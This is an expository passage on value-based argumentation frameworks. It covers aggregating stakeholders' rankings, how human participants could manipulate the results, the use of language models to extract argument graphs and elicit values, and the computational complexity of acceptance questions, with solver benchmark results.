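Voting on each argument separately can give an inconsistent result when the status of an argument depends on several others. Caminada and Pigozzi redraw the bank dilemma as a graph in which "the bank's survival is not critical" and "nationalisation is not legal" both attack the bailout. When stakeholders vote on each argument, they reject both objections and the bailout, so the bailout is OUT although no accepted argument attacks it. Awad and colleagues prove several results showing that no aggregation method can satisfy certain combinations of minimal properties. The plurality rule keeps many desirable properties, but it guarantees a consistent overall result only on some restricted types of graph.

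Caminada and Pigozzi also worry that a consistent result can require a member to defend a decision he disagrees with. If the leader who doubts that nationalisation is legal also doubted that the bank's survival is critical, the vote would be consistent, but the third leader would have to defend a decision against his own judgment. They therefore want the outcome to be *compatible* with every member's view, so that nobody has to argue against their own beliefs to defend it.

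Their *sceptical* operator achieves this in two stages:

1. Accept the arguments that everyone accepts, reject those that everyone rejects, and leave the rest undecided.
2. Withdraw any acceptance if some attacker is not rejected, and any rejection if no attacker is accepted. Repeat until nothing changes.

Under this operator, the group accepts or rejects an argument only when every member does, and it can defend its position. Dunne's uncontested semantics for VAFs has a similar aim. But the group may not reach a decision. In the bank example, the leaders do not all agree on any argument, so the operator leaves everything undecided and the group has no answer about the bailout. The operator also ignores how many people hold each view, so it treats a 99-to-1 split the same as a 50-50 split.

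These methods are also hard to apply to a VAF, where someone can accept both an argument and its attacker. Expert 2 accepts the ban and B, which attacks it, because she thinks the environment outweighs the artisans' difficulties. In a shared graph without values, accepting both is a contradiction, so she could not submit her verdict. A group could still count votes on each argument, including the ban, but it would need another way to test whether the result was coherent.

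In the diesel example, such a vote accepts A, B, D and F, which is also expert 2's verdict. *Disagree and Commit* measures a person's satisfaction with a proposal by counting the arguments on which the two agree. By that measure, the three experts agree with the vote on 14 of 21 judgments and with the collective ranking's verdict on 13. Expert 3 accounts for most of the disagreement with the vote, agreeing with it only about the ban.

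### Combining graphs without values

People may also disagree about attacks between arguments for reasons unrelated to values. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss (2017) study rules for combining different people's argument graphs and ask which points of agreement the combined graph preserves.

In their main example, three people submit graphs without cycles, but a majority vote on the attacks produces a cycle in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. Each person's graph gave a single, definite answer, but the group's graph does not. Two of the three accepted A, but the group's grounded extension contains only D, the one argument that all three accepted.

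A majority vote on which attacks to keep can make a group reject an argument that every member accepts. Suppose three people agree that argument y attacks argument x, but each accepts x because of a different argument that defeats y. The vote keeps y's attack on x, which all three support, and deletes the three attacks on y, which have one supporter each. Nothing then defeats y, so the group rejects x even though every member thinks y fails.

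Chen and Endriss prove that this problem is general. They study rules that keep every unanimous attack, add no attack without a supporter, treat all attacks alike, and decide each attack separately. Except in very small cases, a dictatorship is the only such rule that always preserves an argument's acceptability under grounded, preferred, stable or complete semantics.

Weaker kinds of agreement are easier to preserve. The *nomination rule* includes every attack that at least one person reports, on the principle that a group should take any member's objection seriously. If everyone considers the same set of arguments admissible, the set remains admissible under this rule, because nobody reports an attack within the set, and anyone who reports an attack on it also reports a counterattack from within it. In the example of x and y, the rule keeps all three attacks on y, so x stands.

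In a VAF, the nomination rule deletes an attack only if every stakeholder ranks the target's value above the attacker's. The result is the defeat graph of the incomplete ranking on which they all agree. The rule is unanimous and independent and has no dictator. It escapes the impossibility result because its output need not fit a strict ranking. However, it may delete no attacks at all. The diesel experts agree only that economic viability matters more than infrastructure, and no infrastructure argument attacks an economic viability argument. All eight attacks therefore remain, as does the original stalemate.

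Airiau and colleagues ask whether the differences between people's graphs could be due to values at all, a question that should come before any of these rules. They call a set of graphs *rationalisable* if one shared framework, one assignment of values and a ranking for each person would explain them. The definition allows for people who are unaware of some of the arguments.

Some disagreements fail this test. If one person reports that three arguments attack one another in a circle, and another knows the same arguments but reports none of the attacks, no ranking can explain the second person's graph, because each argument's value would have to rank above its attacker's, which would make the ranking circular. The two must disagree about something else, such as what an argument means or whether an objection is relevant, so asking them to rank their values would not help. The test can show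 when a group is about to use a vote on values to settle a dispute about facts or interpretation, but it does not produce a decision.

### More than one agreement

A collective ranking may also be a poor compromise even if the method that produced it is sound. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) argue that a single consensus may represent nobody when people's values differ substantially. Their method uses numbers instead of a graph of arguments. Each person weights the values and scores how well each option serves each value. The scores are needed because two people who care equally about safety may disagree about whether a private car is safe.

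An earlier method, which the paper uses for comparison, finds one compromise for everyone by minimising the distance from people's individual positions. Defining that distance involves an ethical choice. In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1. If each rating counts equally, minimising the total distance (the utilitarian option) gives a compromise of 3, while minimising the largest individual distance (the egalitarian option) gives 4. The method also allows for positions in between.

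Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead let people form groups. Each person states how far they are willing to move from their own weights and scores. The procedure repeatedly moves each person's position towards those of the people they are connected to, and breaks a connection when the move would exceed someone's limit. Each group that remains connected settles on its own shared position, so the result is several agreements.

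In tests with data from a participatory policy exercise and a European survey of values, people's positions were much closer to their group's agreement than to the single compromise. This is to be expected, because a small group of similar people can always find a closer compromise than a whole population can. Separate agreements make sense when an AI system can treat groups differently, for instance by recommending different journeys to different travellers. But a ban on diesel cars applies to everyone who drives in the city, so the groups would still have to combine their agreements into one decision.

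## Who supplies the arguments and rankings, and can they steer the result?

When the Borda rule combines the three experts' rankings, the panel rejects the ban on diesel cars. Anyone can check the calculation, but people must first supply the arguments, the attacks between them, the value each argument promotes, and the rankings. Changing any one of these can make the panel accept the ban.

The ban is argument A. The collective ranking puts economic viability first, then fairness, the environment and infrastructure.

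| What changes | The panel accepts | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B, D, F | rejected |
| Nobody mentions F, that the city cannot afford additional costs | A, C, E, G | accepted |
| The modeller leaves out F's attack on C, the offer of subsidies | A, C, D, F | accepted |
| The modeller labels the ban with economic viability instead of the environment | A, B, D, F | accepted |
| Expert 2 misreports her ranking | A, B, D, F | accepted |

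All of these changes except the last could be honest. The city might pay for the subsidies out of its existing budget, and then F would not be an objection to C. A ban might save money on health care, so someone could reasonably label it with economic viability. That label protects the ban from both its attackers, because fairness and infrastructure rank lower.

Most omissions don't change the verdict on the ban. Of the other six arguments, only leaving out B (artisans deserve protection) or F reverses it. Of the eight attacks, only leaving out B's attack on A or F's attack on C does. A council could run this check before publishing a decision and tell residents which parts of the graph to examine most closely.

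### Disputed labels

An advocate who knows how the values are ranked has a reason to claim the top value for her argument, because only other arguments with that value could then defeat it.

A new label can also leave the panel without an answer. Suppose the modeller labels argument G (health matters more than the economy) with the value of economic viability, because illness is expensive. F and G then attack each other and share the same value, so no ranking of values can break the deadlock. Every other argument depends on which of the two is accepted, so grounded semantics accepts nothing.

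People can disagree about labels without trying to manipulate the result. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, describe two house buyers who both value fun. One thinks a central location makes a house fun, and the other thinks being close to nature does. Asking them to rank fun against comfort would not reveal this difference.

Their remedy is to let people argue about the label. They treat a value as a way of ordering outcomes, for example from less fun to more fun, and a person has to state what moves an outcome up the order. If someone says "a central location", others can object that city centres are noisy and have too little parking. This adds arguments to the graph, and somebody has to supply those too.

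### Choosing an argument to win

According to Bench-Capon, people who dislike a verdict can add an argument instead of conceding, and they can tell from the graph which kind to add. His rules for this cover disputes with two values. They use the chains from his analysis of cycles, where a chain is a series of arguments for the same value, each attacking the next.

Someone can defeat an argument that everyone accepts by attacking either it or the argument two places before it in the chain, using a new argument that promotes the same value as the one attacked. Attacking the argument just before it in the same way can rescue an argument that nobody accepts. No ranking can cancel these attacks, because the attacking and attacked arguments share a value.

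The same reasoning applies to the diesel dispute, even though it has four values. B defeats the ban, so a campaigner for the ban could add argument H, that poor families beside busy roads breathe the most fumes, so it is unfair to spare artisans at their expense. H is about fairness, as B is, so it defeats B under every ranking. With H added, the panel accepts the ban, which survives under 20 of the 24 strict rankings instead of 18.

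In the other four rankings, D (the objection about charging stations) still defeats the ban. The campaigner can answer D with K, an infrastructure argument that most drivers can charge their cars at home. The ban then survives however anyone ranks the values.

An opponent can undo all this by adding one argument, L, for example that scrapping working cars early causes more pollution than it prevents. L appeals to the same value as the ban, the environment, so it defeats the ban under every ranking. The ban has gone from rejected to objectively accepted to indefensible without anyone changing their priorities.

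People in a debate are supposed to answer one another, so this isn't improper if the arguments are good. But whoever closes the list of arguments can choose the result by closing it after K or after L. A council can limit this power by announcing the deadline in advance and allowing replies to arguments that arrive just before it.

### Misreporting a ranking

Expert 2 favours the ban. She truly ranks economic viability first, then the environment, fairness and infrastructure. Suppose she instead reports the environment first, then economic viability, infrastructure and fairness, while the other two experts report honestly.

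| Value | Borda total if expert 2 is honest | Borda total if she misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 7 | 6 |
| Environmental responsibility | 4 | 5 |
| Social fairness | 5 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 3 |

The environment now ranks above fairness, so B's attack on the ban fails and the panel accepts the ban. Expert 2 reported a ranking she does not hold, and as a result the new collective ranking matches her true one.

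She has to know the other rankings to plan this. If she only moved the environment to the top, it would tie with fairness at 5 points, and the tie-break would decide. Expert 1, who opposes the ban, cannot reliably undo the misreport by misreporting too. The best she can do is raise fairness to a tie with the environment, and the panel still accepts the ban if it breaks the tie in favour of the environment.

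Experts can also manipulate a majority vote on each pair of values. Expert 2 could report the environment first, then fairness, economic viability and infrastructure. Fairness would then beat economic viability by two votes to one, the offer of subsidies would defeat B, and the panel would accept the ban.

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows how general the problem is. It concerns rules that choose one option based on people's rankings. Suppose such a rule can choose any of at least three options, lets people rank them in any order, and doesn't always pick the same person's favorite. Then someone will sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

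In a VAF, people rank values rather than the possible verdicts. Gibbard's version of the theorem still applies, because it covers any procedure that turns what people submit into an outcome without using chance. If at least three verdicts are possible and people may have any preferences among them, every such procedure either has a dictator or leaves someone whose best submission depends on what the others submit.

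The theorem does not apply to a direct vote on the ban because the vote has only two outcomes. Under majority rule, nobody can gain by voting for the side they oppose. Similarly, in a dispute with two values, someone who wants the verdict that her own ranking gives can do no better than report that ranking truthfully. With more values, a collective ranking gives the council a single justification for its decision but also creates opportunities for misreporting, and the council has to weigh the two.

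### Keeping an argument back

A stakeholder may also gain by withholding arguments. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, used game theory to study this. In their model, people simultaneously choose which of their arguments to reveal, and a judge accepts the grounded extension of the resulting graph. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if revealing everything is a best choice for each person, whatever the others do.

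Their first results assumed that people want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* considers the more common case of a person who cares about one *focal* argument and uses the others only to support it.

In one example, argument 1 attacks argument 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 4. One person knows arguments 1 and 4 and wants the judge to accept 4. A second person knows 2, and a third knows 3. If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts 1 and 3 but not 4. If the first person withholds argument 1, the judge accepts 2 and 4.

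Argument 1 hurts her because it *indirectly attacks* argument 4, meaning that a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from 1 to 4. Rahwan and colleagues prove that nobody gains by hiding arguments if nobody knows an argument that directly or indirectly attacks their own focal argument. A new argument can remove another from the grounded extension only by attacking it directly or indirectly. If a person knows no argument that attacks her focal argument in either way, she could reveal her arguments one by one without causing it to lose.

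The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the first person also had an unanswered argument against argument 3, argument 4 would win anyway, so she would gain nothing by hiding argument 1.

The proof is about frameworks without values, but it also applies to a VAF once the labels and the ranking are fixed, because the defeat graph is then an ordinary framework. A ranking only deletes attacks, which cannot create a new path between two arguments, so if the original graph passes the test, the defeat graph of every ranking does too.

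The diesel dispute can fail this test. F attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A, so F indirectly attacks the ban. Expert 2 accepts both F and the ban. If she alone knew how tight the city's budget was, she could get the ban through by withholding that information, without misreporting her values.

These results assume that a verifier stops people from inventing arguments, much as a court punishes perjury. If people can also make up arguments, Rahwan and colleagues also require that no argument outside a person's own set can directly or indirectly defend her focal argument. Public disputes will rarely meet this condition, because it rules out any helpful argument she does not already have. Checking the evidence behind each submission is a more realistic safeguard.

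Participants may also collude or spy on one another. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, finds that argumentation under grounded semantics resists both, in a sense similar to one from voting theory. In voting theory, a rule is resistant if a successful manipulation is computationally hard to find, but that hardness offers little protection in a dispute with only seven arguments.

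### People who do not share a graph

So far, everyone has worked from the same graph, and *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* leaves removing this restriction to future work. But values may influence people before there is a graph to share, by affecting which premises they accept.

Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, model how people tend to build arguments from claims that suit their values. Each person sets a minimum standard for every value, scores each claim against these standards, and uses only the claims that meet them all. The paper compares this to the way someone with high standards for coffee rejects a bad cup that someone who cares little about taste would drink.

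Wallner, Wyner and Zurek use this filter in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* to build a separate graph for each person. In one example, the first person sets minimums of 2 and 1 for two values and scores a claim at 3 and 2, so she can use it. The second sets minimums of 1 and 3 and scores the same claim at 2 and 2, so he discards it because it falls short on the second value. If the claim was a premise open to dispute, he also adopts its negation as a premise.

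Filtering differs from ranking a value low. In a VAF, someone who dislikes public spending on private cars still has the argument for subsidies in her graph, and a ranking determines whether it prevails. In the filtering model, she may never construct the argument. Ranking truth above the other values does not prevent this, because the filter applies earlier, when people decide what to treat as a fact.

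Wallner and colleagues define the group's conclusions as the arguments in everyone's grounded extension. These arguments never attack one another, but the group may be unable to defend them together. In one example, two people accept argument d because they both reject c, which attacks d. One rejects c because of a and the other because of b, but neither accepts the other's reason, so they have no shared defense of d.

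Zurek and Wyner treat each person's standards and scores as private, so an auditor would see the arguments that people put forward but not the values that led them to leave other arguments out. Collecting rankings afterwards would explain only part of the disagreement.

### Extracting the graph with a language model

An organiser with thousands of public comments will probably want a language model to find the arguments and attacks. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested models on part of this job in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. For 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates, they asked models whether one argument attacked the other, supported it or did neither. The best result they report came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which classified 74% of the pairs correctly.

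People also found the task hard. Two coders with expertise in EU politics labelled each pair and agreed on 76.6% of them, and a third settled the rest. On average, then, each of the first two could match the final labels at most about 88% of the time. The model matched fewer, though newer models may do better. But even a model that matched every final label would disagree with at least one of the two coders on every pair they labelled differently.

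Some errors matter more than others. If a model had an independent 74% chance of finding each attack in the diesel dispute, it would have only about a 55% chance of finding both of the attacks on which the rejection of the ban depends.

The extraction method also affects the graph. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two methods on the same debates. One prompts a language model for the relation between two arguments, and the other also uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Prompting alone classed 33% of the possible relations as attacks and 46% as supports, while using the probabilities gave 46% attacks and 35% supports. Prompting alone also produced more attacks by speakers on their own arguments (18% of its attacks, compared with 7% for the other method).

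*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) lists further weaknesses that earlier evaluations found, including sensitivity to prompt wording and difficulty detecting implicit criticism. Failing to detect such criticism could disadvantage tactful stakeholders, since their objections might not become attacks.

Some systems also restrict the shape of the graph. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, note that several graphs can represent one text and that models have difficulty producing a consistent graph in a single pass. Their system therefore works in stages. It does not allow cycles, and when it finds one while attaching leftover statements, it merges the statements involved. Cunningham and colleagues allow an argument in a speech to attack or support only earlier ones.

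Such rules suit these systems, but they could distort a VAF by letting the order of speaking change the result. If only the later speaker's attack survives in the tax dispute, someone who ranks the earlier speaker's value higher will accept both arguments, as in the one-way version of Sarah's choice between a car and a holiday.

A VAF also needs a value label for each argument, and accuracy figures for attack and support do not measure whether those labels are right. Labels may be even harder to assess, since van der Weide's house buyers could fully understand the same argument and still disagree about whether it promotes fun.

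### Asking people for their values

Language models could also interview stakeholders about their priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether a conversation with a model changes the priorities people report. Their preregistered experiment involved 200 adults in the United States.

In each of three rounds, every participant read about someone else's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others, such as a better job in another city against a partner's wish to stay.

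Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The conversations moved people towards personal values such as achievement, and away from social ones such as security and care for others. Compared with the control group, the shift on a six-point questionnaire scale was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. By the third round, later in the same session, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

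The experiment cannot show whether the exchange itself caused the shift, because people who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on that round. It measured what people reported about their values in a single session and did not test whether the shift changed their decisions.

Even a brief shift could matter if someone records a ranking while it lasts. On average, every group began by giving more weight to social values, and the three groups that talked to a model ended up giving more weight to personal ones. A shift like that could swap two values in a ranking. Because all three models moved people in the same direction, asking more people would not average out the effect.

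Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay. If a ranking will decide a real dispute, asking people for it twice, some days apart, would also show which comparisons are too unstable to rely on.

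## How much computation does it take?

A council can work out the city dispute by hand, but a larger dispute needs a computer. The computing time depends on the question. Evaluating one strict ranking is fast on any graph. Checking whether an argument survives under some ranking, or under every ranking, can take far too long if there are many values. If the ranking has ties or gaps, the time depends mainly on the semantics.

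### One strict ranking

If the values are strictly ranked and no cycle of attacks lies within a single value, the defeat graph has no cycles, so the labelling procedure never has to guess or go back. *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2004) gives the running time as proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

They expect this to be enough for most real disputes. A legal case or political decision involves particular parties, whose rankings can be evaluated separately. Ten thousand residents would need at most ten thousand short calculations. The results would cover only those residents' rankings, so an argument they all accept might still fail for someone who joins later.

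### Every possible ranking

The obvious way to learn whether an argument is subjectively or objectively accepted is to try every ranking of the values. With k values there are k! strict rankings (k! is 1 × 2 × … × k). The times below assume 0.126 milliseconds per ranking, the speed Nofal measured in *Algorithms for Argument Systems* (2013) for a simple program on graphs with nine values and at most 20 arguments.

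| Values | Strict rankings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | under 1 millisecond |
| 4 | 24 | 3 milliseconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 8 minutes |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 5 years |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 10 million years |

At ten values, this method takes eight minutes, which would be tolerable for most public decisions, although Kim and colleagues call it impractical. Dunne, in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* (2010), says it becomes impractical at around 15 to 20 values, which fits the table better.

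When there are few values, the method takes little computation however many arguments people add, because adding arguments doesn't change the number of rankings. In the diesel dispute, a council would need 360 evaluations, taking about a twentieth of a second in total, to check which omissions reverse the verdict on the ban under each of the 24 rankings.

Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that subjective acceptance is *NP-complete* and objective acceptance is *coNP-complete*. When there are many values, even a method that avoids trying every ranking is therefore unlikely to be fast in all cases.

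A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For subjective acceptance, the evidence is a ranking under which the argument survives. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" has such evidence. For objective acceptance, this is a ranking under which the argument fails. A question is "complete" for its class if it is at least as hard as any other in the class. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete question would therefore give one for all of them, and whether such a method exists is the open problem of P versus NP.

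A council can justify calling an argument defensible by publishing one ranking under which it survives. For disputes in general, nobody knows a comparably short proof that an argument survives every ranking.

The proof of NP-completeness turns a logic puzzle into a dispute. The puzzle is to make several statements true at once, each of the form "x or y or not z". For each variable, Dunne and Bench-Capon create two values and a circle of four arguments that alternate between them. Ranking one value higher makes the variable true, and ranking the other higher makes it false. Each statement becomes an argument that attacks one main argument and is attacked by arguments for the variable settings that would make the statement true. The statements' arguments share a value with the main argument, so no ranking can cancel their attacks on it. The main argument therefore survives under some ranking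 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

A mediator may want to know which comparison of values an argument depends on. Dunne and Bench-Capon call a comparison *critical* if the argument survives under at least one ranking that includes the comparison and under none that reverses it. In the city example, putting economics above traffic is critical for c. The diesel ban has no critical comparison. Six of the 24 rankings reject it, but each rejection depends on a combination of comparisons. Testing whether a comparison is critical combines an NP question with a coNP question, and Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that this is harder than answering either alone, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. They doubt that the test is worth the effort, although it is trivial for four values.

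Dunne and Bench-Capon report an efficient way to construct a ranking under which a given set of arguments is the preferred extension. An outsider could therefore quickly check whether any ranking would justify a council's complete list of accepted arguments, even when it would be hard to tell whether a single argument could appear on such a list.

### Ties and gaps

A VAF whose values are all tied is an ordinary Dung framework, so if the value ordering can have ties or gaps, the worst cases are as hard as for Dung frameworks.

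| Question | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set an extension? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Is this argument in at least one extension? | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this argument in every extension? | polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does a stable extension exist? | – | – | NP-complete |

The class Π₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either. Showing that an argument is not in every preferred extension requires producing a preferred extension without it. Checking that a set is a preferred extension is hard, because a larger admissible set might contain it.

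These results are another reason to use grounded semantics as a default. But if a ranking is incomplete, running grounded semantics under every strict ranking that fits it can again mean checking too many rankings. Agreement among residents reduces the number quickly. If they can sort ten values into a top group of three, a middle group of four and a bottom group of three, only 3! × 4! × 3! = 864 rankings remain.

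### Why a simple graph may not help

Questions that are hard to decide for Dung's frameworks in general often become easy when the attack graph has a simple structure. Dunne's *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints* (2006) studies disputes in which the arguments fall into two camps and no argument attacks a member of its own camp. For these disputes, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension, and whether it is in all of them. With three camps, both questions are as hard as they are for unrestricted graphs. Even with two camps, deciding whether two given arguments can be accepted together is NP-complete.

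Acceptance is easier to compute when the attack graph has a simple structure, but values remove most of this benefit. In a binary tree, no argument has more than two attackers and the attacks never form a cycle. Without values, such a graph has one extension, which the labelling procedure finds immediately. Dunne proved that with values, subjective acceptance is NP-complete on these graphs, even when no value has more than three arguments.

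Kim and colleagues explain that arguments with the same value are linked even if neither attacks the other. Moving sustainability up a ranking strengthens every sustainability argument, so distant branches of a tree can depend on the same comparison. Dunne adds that searching through orderings of values often stays hard even on simple structures that make it easy to search through sets of arguments.

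He conjectured that subjective and objective acceptance would become easy to decide if no value had more than two arguments, or if there were a fixed limit on the number of attacks between arguments with the same value. Kim and colleagues disproved both conjectures with one construction, which shows that both questions remain hard even when no value has more than two arguments and only one attack connects arguments with the same value.

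### Finding a ranking by following the attacks

When no value has more than two arguments, one can look for a suitable ranking by defending an argument step by step. Kim and colleagues call a successful defence a *certifying path*. In the city example, the path for argument a is a, b, d, c, f:

1. Argument b attacks a, and both are about sustainability, so no ranking cancels the attack. Only d attacks b, so economics must rank above sustainability.
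2. Argument c attacks d, and both are about economics. Only f attacks c, so traffic must rank above economics.
3. Nothing attacks f. The other traffic argument, e, doesn't attack a, d or f, so the defence is complete.

The path gives the ranking T > E > S, the only one of the six under which a is accepted. One can also read the path as a game between a defender and an attacker of a. Because each value has only two arguments, the attacker has at most one possible reply at each turn, so a single game that the defender wins is a complete proof.

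The same method can establish objective acceptance. An argument is objectively accepted if none of its attackers shares its value and none is subjectively accepted after we delete every argument with the original argument's value. The traffic argument e has only one attacker, a, which has a different value. Deleting the traffic arguments removes f, and without f there is no defence of d against c. Therefore a has no certifying path, and e is objectively accepted.

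In a larger dispute, several arguments could defeat b. The search is hard because the defenders must not attack one another, so choosing one early can rule out another that is needed later. If the arguments split into two camps with no attacks within either camp, all the defenders belong to the same camp and cannot conflict. Kim and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for such disputes when no value has more than two arguments. The method doesn't cover the city example, because a, d and b attack one another in a circle of three and cannot be split into two such camps.

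The city example does belong to another easy class. Kim and colleagues draw a line between two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value, and then use *treewidth* to measure how close the resulting graph is to a tree. To find it, they cover the graph with overlapping groups of arguments. Every line must lie inside some group, and the groups must be linked in a tree so that the groups containing any given argument are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the cover that keeps that size as small as possible. The groups {a, b, d}, {a, d, e}, {d, e, f} and {c, d, f} cover the city example, which has treewidth 2.

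When this treewidth is bounded by a constant, subjective and objective acceptance can be decided in linear time. The treewidth stays small, for example, when each value has few arguments and the graph of attacks between values is close to a tree. However, the proof relies on a general theorem that produces slow algorithms in practice, and Dunne had suggested regarding such algorithms as a "proof of concept". Arguments for the same value are also all joined to one another, so fifty of them make the treewidth at least 49. The linear-time result therefore does not help with disputes that have few values and many arguments, but trying every ranking of the values works well for those.

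Dunne's 2010 paper reduces the number of rankings to test. It represents each value as a point and draws an arrow from one value to another wherever an argument for the first attacks an argument for the second. If these arrows form a tree, many rankings have the same effect on a given argument and can be tested together. In an example with six values, this leaves 16 groups to test instead of 720 rankings. For the simplest shapes, the running time grows in proportion to the number of values times the square of the number of arguments. For broader classes, the factor of k! in the running time, where k is the number of values, falls to at most 2ᵏ, which is about a million for 20 values.

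### Satisfiability solvers

Another approach is to translate the dispute into a logical formula and give it to a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. These solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but decades of work have made them very effective on many practical problems.

For Dung frameworks, the translation uses one true-or-false variable for each argument. As *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) sets out, each attack adds a condition that the attacker and the target are not both accepted. Dunne, in *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions*, adds variables for the comparisons between values, so that the solver looks for a ranking and a set of accepted arguments at the same time. The formula has three parts:

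- The comparisons must form a strict ranking. Exactly one of "S above E" and "E above S" is true, and if S is above E and E is above T, then S is above T.
- Two arguments can be accepted together despite an attack only if the ranking cancels it. For f's attack on c, the condition is "not f, or not c, or economics above traffic".
- An accepted argument needs a defence against every attack that succeeds. If a is accepted, then so is d, and sustainability must not rank above economics, because only d can defeat b.

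With the added condition that a is accepted, the solver has to return T > E > S. Comparisons people have already agreed on can be added as further conditions. To test whether e is objectively accepted, Dunne adds a new argument that has the same value as e and is attacked only by e. The new argument is accepted exactly when e is not, so if no ranking makes it accepted, e is objectively accepted.

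The city formula needs 21 variables: six for the arguments, nine for pairs of values and six for the attacks. Dunne reports that the size of the formulas hampered early tests with several hundred arguments and values. Most of that size comes from the rule about chains of comparisons, which needs one condition for every triple of values, or 27 million for 300 values. Few public disputes will involve that many values. Ten values need only 1,000 conditions, which is very few for a current solver.

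### The 2025 solver competition

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) compares programs for Dung frameworks, and several leading entries use satisfiability solvers. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner describe the 2025 edition in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*. The organisers chose 322 frameworks with at least 100 arguments each and gave every program 1,200 seconds of processor time and 32 gigabytes of memory per question. A run that reached either limit counted as 2,400 seconds.

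In February, Wallner (2026) announced the final results in *ICCMA 2025*. The table shows the best average for each of six tasks, taken from ICCMA's *Results and Data*, and the largest number of failures consistent with that average.

| Task | Best program | Average with penalties | Failures out of 322 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in some complete extension? | mu-toksia | 88.2 seconds | at most 11 |
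| Is it in some stable extension? | Fudge | 72.9 seconds | at most 9 |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 127.2 seconds | at most 17 |
| Is it in every stable extension? | Fudge | 103.2 seconds | at most 13 |
| Find one preferred extension | Fudge | 97.7 seconds | at most 13 |
| Find one stable extension | Scallop | 99.0 seconds | at most 13 |

On the first task, mu-toksia averaged 88.2 seconds over 322 frameworks, or about 28,400 seconds in total, so it received at most 11 penalties of 2,400 seconds. It therefore answered at least 311 of the 322 questions (97%), and on the third task it answered at least 305 (95%). The first task is equivalent to asking whether an argument is in some preferred extension, which is NP-complete, while the third is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Although that difference is large in theory, mu-toksia's average was less than 50% higher on the third task than on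 the first.

A separate track tested programs on frameworks that change between questions, as a public dispute changes when people add arguments. The only entries were mu-toksia and Scallop.

| Task on changing frameworks | mu-toksia | Scallop |
|---|---|---|
| In some complete extension? | 450.0 seconds | 354.8 seconds |
| In some stable extension? | 427.6 seconds | 263.2 seconds |
| In every stable extension? | 510.9 seconds | 238.7 seconds |
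| In every preferred extension? | 581.0 seconds | 2,348.9 seconds |

Scallop was faster on the first three tasks. Its last score is close to the maximum penalty, so it must have failed on almost every run that counted. This comparison may be unreliable, because the organisers' earlier slides list 229.6 seconds for Scallop on the same task and the two programs disagreed about one answer.

The ICCMA benchmark files list only arguments and attacks, with no values or rankings, and the frameworks come from sources such as random generators, planning problems and traffic networks. The results are relevant to a VAF after someone has applied an incomplete ranking, because that leaves a Dung framework. They suggest that a cycle or two left by ties will rarely be a practical obstacle in a dispute with fewer than 100 arguments, but they do not measure how long it takes to search through rankings.

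### Tests with values

Nofal did test that search, on randomly generated VAFs. His method starts by assuming that one value ranks first and working out what follows for the argument in question. It compares the other values only if the answer is still open. In the city example, two cases are enough to settle the status of c, which survives f's attack if economics ranks first but is defeated if traffic does. Neither result depends on where sustainability ranks among the remaining values, so c is subjectively but not objectively accepted.

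| Values | Rankings tried, Nofal's method | Time | Rankings tried, simple method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.04 ms | 2 | 0.03 ms |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.9 ms | 120 | 7.2 ms |
| 7 | 5.1 | 11 ms | 5,040 | 221 ms |
| 9 | 5.9 | 103 ms | 362,880 | 45,677 ms |

These are averages, and Nofal's counts include partial rankings. In another test, with 30 arguments and 15 values, the method tried 83 rankings on average out of 1.3 trillion.

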